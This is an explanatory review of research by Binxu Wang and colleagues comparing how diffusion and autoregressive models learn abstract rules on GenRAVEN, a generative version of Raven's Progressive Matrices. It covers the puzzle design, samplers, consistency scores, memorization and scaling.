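# Binxu Wang's work on how diffusion and autoregressive models learn abstract rules

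## The puzzle task, the two kinds of model and how they were scored

A generative model is a neural network that learns from examples and produces new ones like them. The two dominant families are diffusion models, used mostly for images, video and audio, and autoregressive models, used mostly for text and other sequences. Both can produce convincing output even when nobody knows whether they have learned the rules behind their examples or only the examples' appearance.

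Binxu Wang, a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, worked with Jiaqi Shang, a doctoral student in neuroscience at Harvard Medical School, and Haim Sompolinsky, a theoretical neuroscientist who shared the 2024 Brain Prize (Harvard Gazette, *Haim Sompolinsky awarded Brain Prize*, 2024). In *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models when learning* (2024), they asked whether a generative model can infer rules from a finite set of examples and then reason by sampling whatever part of an example is missing. Diffusion models were better at generating whole puzzles, while autoregressive models were better at filling in the missing part of a puzzle.

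The puzzles that obey the rules can be treated as a joint distribution, a single probability distribution over all the variables in a puzzle. Learning the rules then means learning this distribution, and solving a puzzle means sampling the unknown part given the known part. But a finite training set cannot determine which distribution it came from. A distribution containing only the training examples fits them perfectly, and a model that learned it would only copy them. What a network learns instead depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its design and training to favor some solutions over others, which has to be found by experiment.

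The experiment is hard to score on photographs because nobody can write down their true distribution. With artificial data that follow a known rule, one can measure precisely whether a sample obeys the rule, whether it is new, and whether it is a copy. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) give this reason for using such data in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, a later study that they say drew much of its inspiration from early discussions of the Raven's task.

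### Raven's Progressive Matrices and GenRAVEN

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a non-verbal reasoning test that John Raven and Lionel Penrose developed in 1936. In the version relevant here, the test-taker sees a 3×3 grid of panels with the bottom-right one missing, works out the rule that the rows follow, and picks the missing panel from eight options. AI researchers have built large datasets of similar puzzles, such as PGM and RAVEN, and trained networks to pick the right option. A network can sometimes do this by exploiting biases in how the wrong options were made, without processing the grid properly. In the generative version, the model has to produce the missing panel without being given any options.

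GenRAVEN, the dataset of Wang and colleagues, represents puzzle panels as integers instead of pictures. Each panel has nine positions, and each position holds three integers for the shape (0 to 6), size (0 to 9) and color (0 to 9) of the object there. For example, (2, 5, 0) stands for an object of shape 2, size 5 and color 0, while (-1, -1, -1) marks an empty position. The nine panels of a puzzle form a 9×9 grid of positions, so the whole puzzle is a 3×9×9 array of 243 integers. A model therefore has to learn the rule and the format, but not how to recognize shapes in an image.

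A rule applies a relation to an attribute. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, spell out the relations for SimplifiedRPM, a sister dataset that also has 40 rules:

| Relation | What the three panels must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | the same value throughout | 1, 1, 1 |
| Progression (+1, +2, -1 or -2) | a value that changes by the same step | 1, 3, 5 |
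| Arithmetic (+ or -) | a third value equal to the sum or difference of the first two | 1, 3, 4 |
| AND | in the third panel, the values present in both earlier panels | {0}, {0, 1}, {0} |
| OR | in the third panel, the values present in either earlier panel | {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1} |
| XOR | in the third panel, the values present in exactly one earlier panel | {0}, {0, 1}, {1} |

Counting each step and sign separately gives ten relations. There are 40 rules, ten for each of four slots. Shape, size and color have one slot each, while number (how many objects a panel holds) and position (which places they occupy) share the fourth. Shang and colleagues explain that in the sister dataset, number and position share a slot because they wanted each row to follow only one rule. Objects that keep the same positions across a row also keep the same number, so any row with "constant position" would also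 have "constant number".

Five of the 40 rules are held out of training to test a further step of abstraction, applying a familiar relation to a new attribute. For example, a model trained on rows of constant shape and rows of constant size may never have seen rows of constant color, and the experimenters can check whether it generates them anyway.

To make a row, the generating program starts with a rule, such as progression +2 on size. It draws three values that fit, say 1, 3 and 5, and makes every object size 1 in the first panel, size 3 in the second and size 5 in the third. It then fills in the other attributes, redrawing any that happen to follow a rule of their own.

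Wang and colleagues deliberately designed the rows so that the first two panels leave the rule ambiguous and the third settles it. For example, if the objects are size 1 in the first panel and size 3 in the second, the rule could be progression +2, which would make the third size 5, or addition, which would make it 4. It could also be OR or XOR, either of which would put both sizes 1 and 3 in the third panel. If all the objects in the first two panels shared a color, constant color would be possible too. The solver therefore has to infer the rule from the two complete rows above the incomplete bottom row. However, two panels that each contain mixed sizes already exclude progressions and sums on size, because those rules use a single size per panel.

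For each rule, the program made 1.2 million rows and randomly grouped them in threes to form 400,000 puzzles. Most of the models trained on a sample of 4,000 puzzles per rule.

### How a diffusion model makes a puzzle

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes diffusion as a forward and a reverse process. The forward process gradually turns data into noise and needs no learning. The network learns the reverse process, which turns noise back into data.

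In training, the procedure takes a real puzzle and mixes it with random Gaussian noise:

noisy puzzle = √a × puzzle + √(1 − a) × noise

The puzzle is almost intact when *a* is near 1 and almost gone when *a* is near 0. The network receives the mixture and the noise level and predicts the added noise. Its error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. Over many puzzles and noise levels, it learns which direction leads from a corrupted array back toward a plausible one.

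To generate a sample, the diffusion model starts from an array of pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise in it and removes a little. All 243 numbers change at each step. Coarse structure tends to appear before detail, and a value that looks settled halfway through can still change.

This method works on continuous numbers, but GenRAVEN contains integers. Wang and colleagues treated the integers as continuous, rescaled them for training, and rounded the model's converted output to the nearest integer. For size, rescaling means subtracting 2.5 and dividing by 3.5. An output of 0.75 converts back to 5.125 and rounds to size 5. Rounding removes errors smaller than half a unit, but a larger error changes the object's size and can break the rule for its row.

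Wang and colleagues tested three diffusion models. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the first, DiT, or diffusion transformer. It cuts an image into patches and feeds them as tokens to a transformer, a network in which each token can draw on information from the others. For GenRAVEN, each patch is a single grid position, which gives 81 tokens of three numbers each. SiT uses the same network but trains it to predict the velocity along a straight path between puzzle and noise. EDM uses a UNet, a convolutional network that processes the grid at several resolutions. Wang and colleagues had it shrink the grid from 9×9 to 3×3 to a single cell, so that the middle level has one cell per panel.

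By default, all three used deterministic samplers, with 100 denoising steps for DiT and 18 for EDM. The starting noise therefore determined which puzzle each model generated.

### How an autoregressive model makes a puzzle

An autoregressive model writes the joint probability of a puzzle X as a product of conditional ones:

p(X) = p(x1) p(x2|x1) p(x3|x1, x2) ...

Each factor is the probability of one element given everything before it. The identity is exact for any order of the elements, but the model has to use one. Wang and colleagues list the nine positions of the first panel, then the nine of the second, and so on along each row from top to bottom. This gives a sequence of 81 tokens, one per position, with a special start token in front. In training, the model predicts the next token from the ones before it. In generation, it begins with the start token, draws the first token from its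 predicted probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it has generated all 81.

Separate embedding layers turn an object's three integers, for shape, size and color, into vectors that each fill a third of the token. At the output, the model splits its internal state into three parts again and decodes each attribute separately.

A model that generates a puzzle this way can't revise what it has already produced. Once the first row is finished, it either follows a rule or doesn't, and the model has to generate the next two rows without changing it.

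The two autoregressive models are GPT2 and Mamba. GPT2 is a transformer, which can directly access every earlier token. Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps an internal state and updates it with each new token.

The fairest comparison is between the small models, DiT-S, SiT-S and GPT2-S. Each has 12 layers, six attention heads and a width of 384 (the length of the vector that represents a token). They also use the same object-by-object tokens and train for the same number of steps. They differ mainly in how they learn and how they sample. GPT2-M has 24 layers and a width of 768, giving it about eight times as many weights in its layers as the small models. Comparing it with DiT-S or SiT-S therefore gives the autoregressive side an advantage in size.

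### The two tasks and the scores

In unconditional generation, the model generates a whole puzzle from scratch. The score measures whether the puzzle is consistent with itself, because there is no right answer to compare it with. For each row, Wang and colleagues list which of the 40 rules apply. A row is valid if at least one does. A puzzle counts toward C3 if the same rule holds in all three rows, and toward C2 if a rule holds in two.

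Suppose a model produces a puzzle in which the sizes are 1, 3, 5 in the first row, 0, 2, 4 in the second and 4, 6, 8 in the third. All three rows are valid and follow the same rule, progression +2, so the puzzle counts toward C3. If the last panel had size 9 instead, the third row would be 4, 6, 9, which fits no rule on size. If nothing else in that row followed a rule, only two of the three rows would be valid and the puzzle would fail C3. If every object in that row had shape 1, the row would be valid under the constant shape rule, but the puzzle would still fail C3 because no single rule would cover all three rows.

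C3 is by far the stricter measure. In *Do diffusion models generalize on abstract rules for reasoning?*, an earlier paper on diffusion models alone, Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky (2024) calculated the scores expected by chance. When attribute values are drawn uniformly at random, 16.9% of rows are valid and only 0.03% of puzzles reach C3. The paper also breaks the task into four conditions, from local to global. Each position must hold legal values or be properly empty, which rules out values such as (-1, 4, 2). The first two panels of a row must leave at least one rule possible, the third must complete one, and all rows must follow the same rule.

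In panel completion, or conditional generation, the model sees eight panels and generates the ninth. The comparison paper used 50 new puzzles per rule and measured accuracy as the share of completed puzzles that reach C3. In the example above, the model would see the first two rows, then a panel with objects of size 4 and one with objects of size 6. Any ninth panel whose objects all have size 8 would pass, whatever their shape, color, number or arrangement. Most puzzles therefore have many correct answers, unlike those in the multiple-choice test.

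An autoregressive model takes the start token and the 72 tokens of the eight given panels as input, then generates the nine tokens of the ninth panel. The comparison paper is inconsistent about how it sampled those nine tokens. Its main text gives a temperature of 1.0, which means sampling from the model's own probabilities, but its appendix gives greedy sampling, which takes the most likely value each time. A diffusion model has learned to denoise all the panels at once, so it needs an extra procedure, called inpainting, to make the new panel fit the eight given ones.

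C3 and the valid-row count cannot distinguish new puzzles from copied ones, since every training puzzle passes both. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured memorization, the share of generated material with an exact duplicate in the training set. They measured it for whole puzzles, rows and panels, and again for rows and panels reduced to a single attribute. Small pieces recur by chance because, for example, the shapes in one panel can be arranged in only a limited number of ways. The researchers therefore also counted matches with a control set of 4,000 puzzles per rule that the models never saw. If the generated pieces match the control set as often as the training set, the overlap is what the rules alone would produce. A higher rate of matches with the training set suggests copying.

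## Generating whole puzzles from scratch in the 2024 experiments

Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky first studied diffusion models alone, in a paper for the 2024 Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience. Their main example was DiT-S. After training, 55.1% of the puzzles it generated followed one rule in all three rows (C3), compared with 0.03% by chance, and 73.9% of its rows were valid, compared with 16.9% by chance.

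The results show that DiT-S coordinates its rows. If each row had a 73.9% chance of being valid, independently of the others, all three would be valid in about 40% of puzzles. Three valid rows that each followed one of the 35 training rules at random would share a rule in only about one in 1,200 puzzles. DiT-S produced three valid rows with the same rule more than half the time. Its failures were also clustered. The C3 puzzles account for 55.1 of the 73.9 percentage points of valid rows, so only about 42% of the rows in the other puzzles were valid.

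### Local structure before global structure

Wang and colleagues tracked the four conditions, which ranged from legal values at each position to the same rule in every row, during training. They divided each curve by its own maximum to show how quickly the model approached its best level on each condition. The curves rose in order from the most local condition to the most global.

Some of this order is unavoidable, because a row can't follow a rule that its first two panels already exclude, and rows can't share a rule that they don't follow. But the definitions don't require the normalized curves to rise at different times, so the gaps between them give some evidence about how the model learns.

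A later experiment gives weaker support than it first appears to. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller diffusion transformer on 6×6 Latin squares, grids in which each of six symbols appears once in every row and column. The model produced valid rows well before valid columns, which they interpreted as learning local structure first. But swapping the rows and columns of a Latin square gives another Latin square, so the rule itself can't make rows easier to learn. The cause must lie somewhere in the network or its training. GenRAVEN does distinguish local from global structure, because each row must follow a rule and all the rows must follow the same one.

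The transformer DiT-S did better with one token per object position than with one token per panel. Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models*, add that the panel version trained much faster. With panel tokens, the network has to pack 27 numbers into one vector before it can compare panels, whereas with object tokens it can compare individual objects directly.

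DiT-S also beat EDM, the UNet, at all three sizes tested. The conference paper takes both results as a sign that attention between individual objects is important for inferring rules. The token comparison is better evidence because the UNet also has attention layers, including at the full 9×9 resolution.

### Diffusion against autoregressive models

The November 2024 comparison added GPT2 and Mamba. The best diffusion model, SiT-S, reached C3 in 70.9% of its puzzles. The best autoregressive model, GPT2-M, reached it in 34.6%, despite being much larger. In general, SiT did best, followed by DiT and EDM, then GPT2 and Mamba.

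DiT-S also generated consistent puzzles more often than GPT2-S, its matched autoregressive model. No autoregressive model scored above 34.6%, while DiT-S had scored 55.1% in the conference paper.

Other parts of the ranking are harder to interpret. Mamba trained for 250,000 steps and GPT2 for a million, so Mamba's low score may partly reflect its shorter training. SiT-S and DiT-S share a network but differ in both their training target and the numerical method that turns noise into a puzzle, and either difference could explain SiT's lead.

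Wang and colleagues hypothesize that GPT2 struggles to generate whole puzzles because small errors compound when a model generates one token at a time, an argument made by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each of 81 tokens had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only 44% of sequences would be free of errors. At 2%, the figure would be 19%. The real relation is looser, since errors aren't independent and many values in a puzzle have no bearing on its rule. Wang and colleagues suggest testing whether a better search method, such as beam search, which keeps several partial sequences during generation, would improve GPT2's results.

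The other half of the hypothesis, that a diffusion model can revise any part of the puzzle until the end, is true in principle, but such revision doesn't always happen. Drozdova, Nguyen and Fleuret (2026), in *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct*, found that standard diffusion sampling can preserve early mistakes because each step stays close to the current noisy state. When they removed the direct dependence on that state, without retraining the network, the share of valid solutions to Sudoku puzzles with 21 clues rose from 31% to 95%. So a diffusion model may have learned a good deal about the rules and still fail to apply it during sampling.

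The two families also sampled differently in the 2024 comparison, which complicates the result. GPT2 sampled at temperature 1.0, so it could draw an unlikely value at any step, while the diffusion models used deterministic samplers. A lower temperature might have made GPT2's puzzles more consistent, at some cost in variety. (At temperature zero it would produce the same puzzle every time, since it always begins from the same start token.)

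This comparison is fairer than it sounds. Temperature 1.0 samples from the distribution GPT2 has learned, without sharpening it, and a deterministic diffusion sampler is meant to do the same for a diffusion model. Drozdova and colleagues explain that deterministic and stochastic diffusion samplers have the same target distribution in theory. They differ in practice because the network is imperfect and the number of steps is finite.

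Deterministic sampling may not give diffusion models their best scores either. In *Can Continuous-Time Diffusion Models Generate and Solve Globally Constrained Discrete Problems?*, Drozdova and colleagues (2026) used a single trained network to generate complete Sudoku grids from scratch. With deterministic sampling, 0.03% of the grids were valid, compared with 11.7% with stochastic sampling. For 7×7 Latin squares, the rates were 75% with a deterministic sampler and 99% with a stochastic sampler with tuned noise. The puzzles and networks differ from those in the GenRAVEN experiments, so these results can't show how a stochastic sampler would have performed there, but they make it plausible that it would have raised the diffusion scores. Settling the question would require rerunning the experiments with several samplers for diffusion and several temperatures for GPT2.

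### Which rules each family failed on

Wang and colleagues also counted how often the models generated C3 puzzles under each rule. Diffusion models rarely generated them for logical rules on sets of attribute values, such as XOR on shape. For example, if the first panel contains circles and triangles and the second contains triangles and squares, the third must contain only circles and squares, because XOR excludes the triangles that appear in both. The number and position of the shapes don't matter. The model has to identify all the shapes in each of the first two panels, compare the two sets, and fill the third panel based on the result. Wang and colleagues later linked this weakness to a broader difficulty with rules that relate many values to one another.

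GPT2 did better than diffusion on those rules, but failed badly on rules about number and position. For example, under progression +1 on number, if the first panel has three objects and the second has four, the third must have exactly five. GPT2 generates the panel's nine positions one at a time, so it has to leave four empty.

GPT2 also failed to learn the AND rule on position. Under this rule, if the first panel has objects at the top left, center and bottom right, and the second has them at the top left, center and top right, the third must have them at the top left and center only. The failure is rather surprising because when GPT2 generates a position in the third panel, the same position in the two earlier panels is always nine and 18 tokens back, and a transformer can attend to both directly. Wang and colleagues don't explain the failure, but they suggest trying a position encoding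 that carries more information about the layout of the grid. GPT2 was also less successful than diffusion at progressions and arithmetic on attribute values.

These counts measure how often a model generates a rule, which isn't quite the same as whether it can follow the rule. A model generating puzzles from scratch isn't required to use XOR on shape, so a low count could mean that it often attempts the rule and fails, or that it rarely attempts it. Panel completion comes closer to testing ability because the given rows determine the rule.

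### Copying from the training set

Wang and colleagues found very different patterns of copying in the two families:

| Share with an exact copy in the training set | DiT-S | GPT2-M |
|---|---|---|
| Whole puzzles | 0% | 4.1% |
| Rows | 0% | 14.9% |
| Panels | 34.0% | 26.8% |

The zeros for DiT-S come from 800,000 puzzles generated over the course of training. The conference paper had already reported no copied puzzles or rows among 200,000 puzzles, though 32% of panels were copied. Exact matching would miss a copied row if even one irrelevant color were changed. Wang and colleagues also compared rows one attribute at a time, which would catch such cases, and found matches for only 0.9%, 0.2% and 0.2% of DiT-S's rows on the three attributes. This check would still miss a row that differed from a training row by a single object in every attribute.

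The 34.0% of DiT-S's panels that matched training panels need not have been copied. A panel with one object has nine possible positions, seven shapes, ten sizes and ten colors, which makes 6,300 possible panels. The training set contains more than a million panels, so simple ones like these will recur whether or not a model copies. DiT-S's panels also matched the unseen control puzzles about as often as the training puzzles, which is why Wang and colleagues call the overlap "benign". The overlap rose quickly early in training and then stayed level.

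Chance can't explain GPT2-M's copied rows in the same way. Even a row of three one-object panels has about 250 billion possible forms before a rule is applied. GPT2-M's matches with the training and control sets rose together for about the first 250,000 of its million training steps, after which its rows matched the training set more often.

Copying accounts for only part of GPT2-M's consistency score. Every copied puzzle reaches C3, and copies make up about 12% of its C3 puzzles, which leaves roughly 30% of everything it generated as both new and consistent. Of all the rows it generated, 14.9% were copies, but only 4.1 percentage points of that came from puzzles copied whole. The rest, more than two-thirds of the copied rows, were in puzzles that were new as a whole. GPT2-M was partly recombining memorized rows, whereas DiT-S built new rows out of panels that were often familiar. Wang and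 colleagues take the copying as a sign that autoregressive models lack understanding of the rules, which seems too strong when about 85% of GPT2-M's rows were not copies.

The models in the table also differ in size. GPT2-M has several times as many weights as DiT-S, and larger models can usually memorize more. Wang and colleagues compared a GPT model and a diffusion transformer of the same depth and width on another task, group parity, which requires an even number of "on" bits in each group. The GPT model began copying much sooner, and a larger GPT model began sooner still. If the same holds for GenRAVEN, GPT2-M's size widened the gap in copying but didn't create it. Training length also matters, because a GPT2-M stopped at 250,000 steps would have shown little excess copying.

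### Rules left out of training

The two 2024 papers differ on whether diffusion models generate the five held-out rules. In the conference paper, Wang and colleagues report that DiT-S generated rows and whole puzzles following these rules more often than chance. For example, it produced rows of constant color. Early in training, it generated held-out and trained rules at similar rates. Later, the held-out rules became rarer while the trained ones became more common. Wang and colleagues describe this as the model overgeneralizing early and then learning to restrain it.

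The November comparison is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues report that the trained diffusion models still generated some single rows that followed held-out rules, but no C3 puzzles that did.

Timing may explain part of the difference, since the conference paper describes a decline and the comparison describes the models' final results. The baseline may explain more, because a model could beat it with only a handful of puzzles that reach C3. Random values reach C3 in 0.03% of puzzles across all 40 rules together, which averages less than one puzzle in 100,000 for each rule.

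Even for single rows, scoring above chance is weak evidence if chance means random values. With two objects in each panel and every color drawn at random from ten, all six colors match in one row out of 100,000. A model that has learned only that the objects in a panel often share a color, and picks that color at random for each panel, would produce a row of constant color one time in 100. That is a thousand times the random rate, yet the model has learned no relation between panels. The conference paper's evidence that DiT-S carried the relation "constant" over to color would be stronger if it used a baseline like this one.

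The later decline can be explained fairly simply by the training data. The generating program redraws any attribute that happens to follow a second rule, so constant color should be almost absent from the training set, even rarer than if each panel's color were random. As a model fits this data more closely, it will stop producing constant color. Generalizing to a held-out rule in this experiment therefore means departing from the training distribution, which ordinary training makes less likely.

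## Completing a missing panel, and the effect of more data and larger models

GPT2-M was worse than the diffusion models at generating whole puzzles but better at filling in the ninth panel. In Wang and colleagues' tests on new puzzles from all 40 rules, GPT2-M produced a correct panel 62.4% of the time. The same trained DiT-S network got 45.2% right with the Twisted Diffusion Sampler and 26.1% with Repaint, a simpler and more popular sampling method.

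The conference paper had already reported completion results for DiT-S of 28.7% on the 35 trained rules and 8.2% on the five held-out rules, against 2.2% and 3.5% by chance. Weighted by the number of rules, these average 26.1%, so this is probably the Repaint result again. GPT2's advantage disappears on held-out rules, where Wang and colleagues report that diffusion models did as well or better with either sampler.

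GPT2-M also had two advantages in this test. It has several times as many weights as DiT-S, and every one of its training examples includes this task, because completing the ninth panel is the last nine steps of generating a puzzle. DiT-S never trains on eight clean panels and one noisy one, because all nine panels in each of its training examples carry the same amount of noise.

### How Repaint and the Twisted Diffusion Sampler fill in a panel

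*RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) fills holes in photographs using a diffusion model trained only on whole images. Applied to a puzzle, the method starts with noise in the whole grid. At each step the network denoises the whole grid a little, but RePaint keeps the result only for the missing ninth panel. It replaces the other eight with the real panels, mixed with fresh noise at the level for that step. The next step runs on the combined grid.

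This only approximates the conditional distribution, because the network receives noisy copies of the eight known panels. A correct sampler would use their exact values at every step. The lost information matters in GenRAVEN, where neighboring sizes are only 0.29 apart after rescaling. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 makes a single object of size 4 hard to tell from one of size 5. By the time the noise is low enough to tell whether the bottom row begins 4, 6 or 5, 6, the sampler can no longer change the ninth panel much.

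Lugmayr and colleagues noticed a related problem with Repaint: it adds noise to the known part independently of the generated part, so the two can be inconsistent. The network can reduce the mismatch, but the next step introduces another. To fix this, they add noise back to the combined grid and repeat the step several times before moving on. On photographs, the benefit leveled off at about ten repeats.

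Without the repeats, Repaint is identical to the older replacement method, as *Bridging Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025) points out. *Diffusion probabilistic modeling of protein backbones in 3D for the motif-scaffolding problem* (2022) proves that the replacement method has an error that improving the network cannot remove. Repeating steps helps, but doesn't make the method an exact sampler.

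The Twisted Diffusion Sampler comes from Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*. It works with a population of candidates instead of one. The crude way to do this would be to generate many whole puzzles and keep those whose first eight panels match the real ones. In practice none would, since 216 integers would have to agree. The twisted sampler therefore steers and selects the candidates while they are still noisy:

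1. It starts with K grids of pure noise.
2. For each candidate, the network estimates the clean puzzle. The sampler calculates a fit, which is higher the closer the first eight panels of that estimate are to the real ones.
3. It moves each candidate one denoising step, bending the step in the direction that improves the fit.
4. It gives each candidate a weight.
5. It draws K candidates from the population in proportion to their weights, so that good ones multiply and poor ones disappear. Then it returns to step 2.

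The weight is

weight = [p(new | old) × fit(new)] / [q(new | old) × fit(old)]

where p is the probability of the move under the ordinary model and q is its probability under the steered one. The division by q corrects for the steering. If a move doubles the fit but is only half as likely under the ordinary model as under the steered one, its weight is 1 and the candidate gains nothing.

The fit doesn't include the ninth panel, but a candidate whose ninth panel breaks the rule should still fit worse, because that panel tends to pull the network's estimate of the other eight away from their real values.

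Wu and colleagues proved that the weighted population converges to the model's own conditional distribution as K goes to infinity. The answers can still be wrong, because the model may have learned the wrong distribution. With a finite K the sampler is approximate, and with a single candidate it can only steer, not select. The amount of computation grows in proportion to K. In a task with handwritten digits, 64 candidates gave nearly perfect accuracy and even two could beat the simpler methods, but the number needed varies with the problem. Wang and colleagues don't say how many they used, so more candidates might have raised the 45.2%.

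### Completion compared with generation

Wang and colleagues were surprised that diffusion models generally did worse at completion than at generation, since filling in one panel seems easier than making nine. They suspect that the conditional samplers are still inadequate. The increase from 26.1% to 45.2% supports this explanation, because it came from changing only the sampler.

The comparison is also uneven because DiT-S can favor the rules it handles well when it generates from scratch. The completion test gives all 40 rules equal weight, including the set rules that DiT-S rarely generates and the five rules it never trained on. If DiT-S failed every puzzle from those five rules, its accuracy on the trained rules would be 51.7%, not far below the 55.1% of the puzzles it generated from scratch that reached C3 in the conference paper.

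Models tend to be better at completing the rules they generate more often. Across rules, the correlation between generation frequency and completion performance is 0.843 for DiT-S and 0.587 for GPT2-M, which Wang and colleagues take as a hint that the models use one mechanism for both tasks. The reported p-values match a calculation over all 40 rules, so the held-out rules are evidently included. They probably raise the correlation for DiT-S, which generated no consistent puzzles under them and was poor at completing them. For GPT2-M, generation frequency accounts for only about a third of the variation in completion performance, so there may be rules that it can follow when it sees two examples but seldom produces unprompted.

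### More puzzles and larger models

Wang and colleagues usually trained on 4,000 puzzles per rule, but also tried 400, 40,000 and 400,000. With 400, completion collapsed in both diffusion and autoregressive models, and so did generation from scratch in the diffusion models. Above that, diffusion models improved at both tasks as the data grew. GPT2 improved at completion before levelling off, but its generation from scratch got sharply worse. The decline was faster for GPT2-S than for GPT2-M.

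In this experiment, the threshold for learning the rules fell between 400 and 4,000 puzzles per rule, and Wang and colleagues ran nothing in between. They note that either number is far more than a person needs. More data made little difference to the diffusion models' completion of held-out rules. That isn't surprising, since extra puzzles from the same 35 rules give no examples of the other five.

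The effect of model size depended on the architecture and the amount of data. At 4,000 puzzles per rule, larger versions of EDM, GPT2 and Mamba generated more consistent puzzles than smaller ones, but larger versions of DiT and SiT did no better and sometimes did worse. The conference paper had found the same contrast between DiT and the UNet. With more data, larger diffusion models gained more than smaller ones, so 4,000 puzzles per rule may have been too few for a larger DiT to help. GPT2-M also gained more from extra data than GPT2-S did when completing a missing panel.

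### Compounding errors or copying?

Wang and colleagues suggest that small errors compound as GPT2 generates a sequence, but they didn't test this. If errors do compound, GPT2 should do much better when generating nine tokens than when generating 81. At 99% accuracy per token, all nine would be correct about 91% of the time, while all 81 would be correct about 44% of the time.

GPT2-M's scores don't fit a constant error rate per token. Its 34.6% at generation would imply an error rate of 1.3%, which predicts 89% at completion instead of the actual 62.4%. A completion score of 62.4% would imply an error rate of about 5%, which predicts that fewer than 2% of whole puzzles would be consistent. The errors must be concentrated in certain places, presumably in the third panel of each row, which has to satisfy the rule set by the first two.

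Counting rows instead of tokens works better. If GPT2-M failed nearly all the held-out puzzles, its completion accuracy on trained rules would be about 71%. At that rate, it would get three rows right 36% of the time, which is close to 34.6%. So GPT2-M may be about as accurate on each row when it generates a puzzle as when it completes one, but generating a puzzle requires three correct rows. The match is partly luck, because this calculation ignores that the model can choose any rule in the first row and must begin later rows in a way that is compatible with it.

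Sampling temperature could also explain some of the difference. If the paper's appendix is correct that completion used greedy decoding, GPT2 avoided unlikely values in that task but could still pick them in generation, where it sampled at temperature 1.0.

None of this explains why more data made GPT2 worse at generating puzzles. It got better at completing them, which suggests that its predictions were improving, so there should have been fewer errors to compound.

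Copying is a possible explanation, though this is an inference and Wang and colleagues don't propose it. They trained GPT2 for 1,000,000 steps with 64 puzzles per step. If every run was that long, the number of times GPT2 saw each puzzle varied enormously:

| Puzzles per rule | Total, counting 40 rules | Times seen |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16,000 | about 4,000 |
| 4,000 | 160,000 | about 400 |
| 40,000 | 1.6 million | about 40 |
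| 400,000 | 16 million | about 4 |

After seeing a puzzle 4,000 times, GPT2 may have memorized it. It could then generate consistent puzzles by reproducing memorized ones, but this wouldn't help it complete new puzzles. That would explain why, in the results section, completion had collapsed at 400 puzzles per rule while the consistency of puzzles generated from scratch had not yet declined. The paper's discussion contradicts this result, however, by stating that both model families also failed at generation. With a larger training set, GPT2 would have to rely on the rules, and its consistency could fall even as it learned them better.

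The timing of GPT2-M's copying fits this reading. In the 4,000-puzzle run, its excess copying began at around 250,000 steps, when it had seen each puzzle about 100 times. At 40,000 puzzles per rule, it would never have seen each puzzle that often. Wang and colleagues timed the onset of copying on group parity, where a GPT model needed roughly 400 repeats per example and a matched diffusion transformer needed 10,000 or more. This difference may be why the diffusion models failed at 400 puzzles per rule instead of copying. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found that models trained on next-token prediction memorize excessively on small algorithmic tasks, while diffusion models give more original output.

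Exact copying can't fully explain the drop in GPT2-M's consistency if that drop continued substantially beyond 4,000 puzzles per rule. At that size, only 4.1% of its output was copied whole, so losing those copies would lower consistency by about four percentage points. Copied rows might explain more of the drop. Overconfidence might too, since a model trained on the same puzzles hundreds of times gives less probability to alternatives and is less likely to draw a wrong value at temperature 1.0. Measuring the copying rate at all four dataset sizes would help separate these explanations.

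### Whether the contrast is inherent

GPT2 used one fixed order, and research on Sudoku suggests that the order matters a great deal. Some cells follow immediately from the clues, while others can be worked out only after those are filled in. A model that goes from left to right has to fill in hard cells before the easy ones that would help.

*Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites an autoregressive model that solved 9.7% of a set of easier Sudoku puzzles without a learned order and 87.2% with one. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), an autoregressive baseline stayed at 0% as it grew from 22 million to 134 million parameters, while diffusion models improved with size. The paper attributes this failure to compounding errors and calls it structural. That is hard to accept as a claim about autoregressive models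 in general, since changing the order was enough to raise the other model's score to 87.2%.

Order matters just as much for diffusion. Masked diffusion, a variant for discrete data, starts with the unknown tokens hidden and reveals them gradually, normally without changing them afterward. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) raised a trained masked diffusion model's Sudoku accuracy from under 7% to about 90% by using the model's own predictions to choose which cells to reveal next. In *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026), a learned order solved 91.8% of puzzles, compared with 76.6% for an order based on human solving logic.

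Wewer, Pogodzinski and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning with Denoising Models*, found a similar effect in continuous diffusion, which is closer to DiT and SiT. They used Sudoku grids made of images of handwritten digits, with at least 55 of the 81 cells missing. The same trained network solved 1.0% of the puzzles when it denoised all the missing cells together, 2.4% when it denoised them one by one in random order, and 51.6% when it denoised the most certain cell first. Their framework treats generating everything together and generating one piece at a time as two ends of a range, and a single network can do either.

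They also trained an ordinary diffusion model specifically to complete grids, with the known cells as an extra input. It solved only 0.8% of the hardest puzzles but 99.4% of those with 27 or fewer cells missing. The GenRAVEN test removes nine of 81 positions. The puzzles are very different, but the result suggests that training DiT-S for completion might have helped it more than a better sampler would.

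Flexibility makes training harder. Kim and colleagues explain that an autoregressive model learns one prediction problem per position, whereas masked diffusion must learn to predict from every possible set of visible tokens. Some of those problems are computationally intractable even for simple data. Learning a useful order is also challenging, according to *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026), which reports faster training when a Sudoku solver supplied the order.

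Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On Powerful Ways to Generate*, argue that the freedom to choose an order adds little computational power in itself. They proved that a left-to-right model with a comparable architecture can carry out the same process by stating each token's position along with its value. Being able to erase and rewrite does add power. Their model with that ability solved 99.28% of Sudoku puzzles after training on 100 examples, compared with 89.49% for an any-order model trained on 1.8 million. The proof concerns what a network can compute in principle, so it doesn't show what GPT2 or DiT would learn from 4,000 puzzles per rule.

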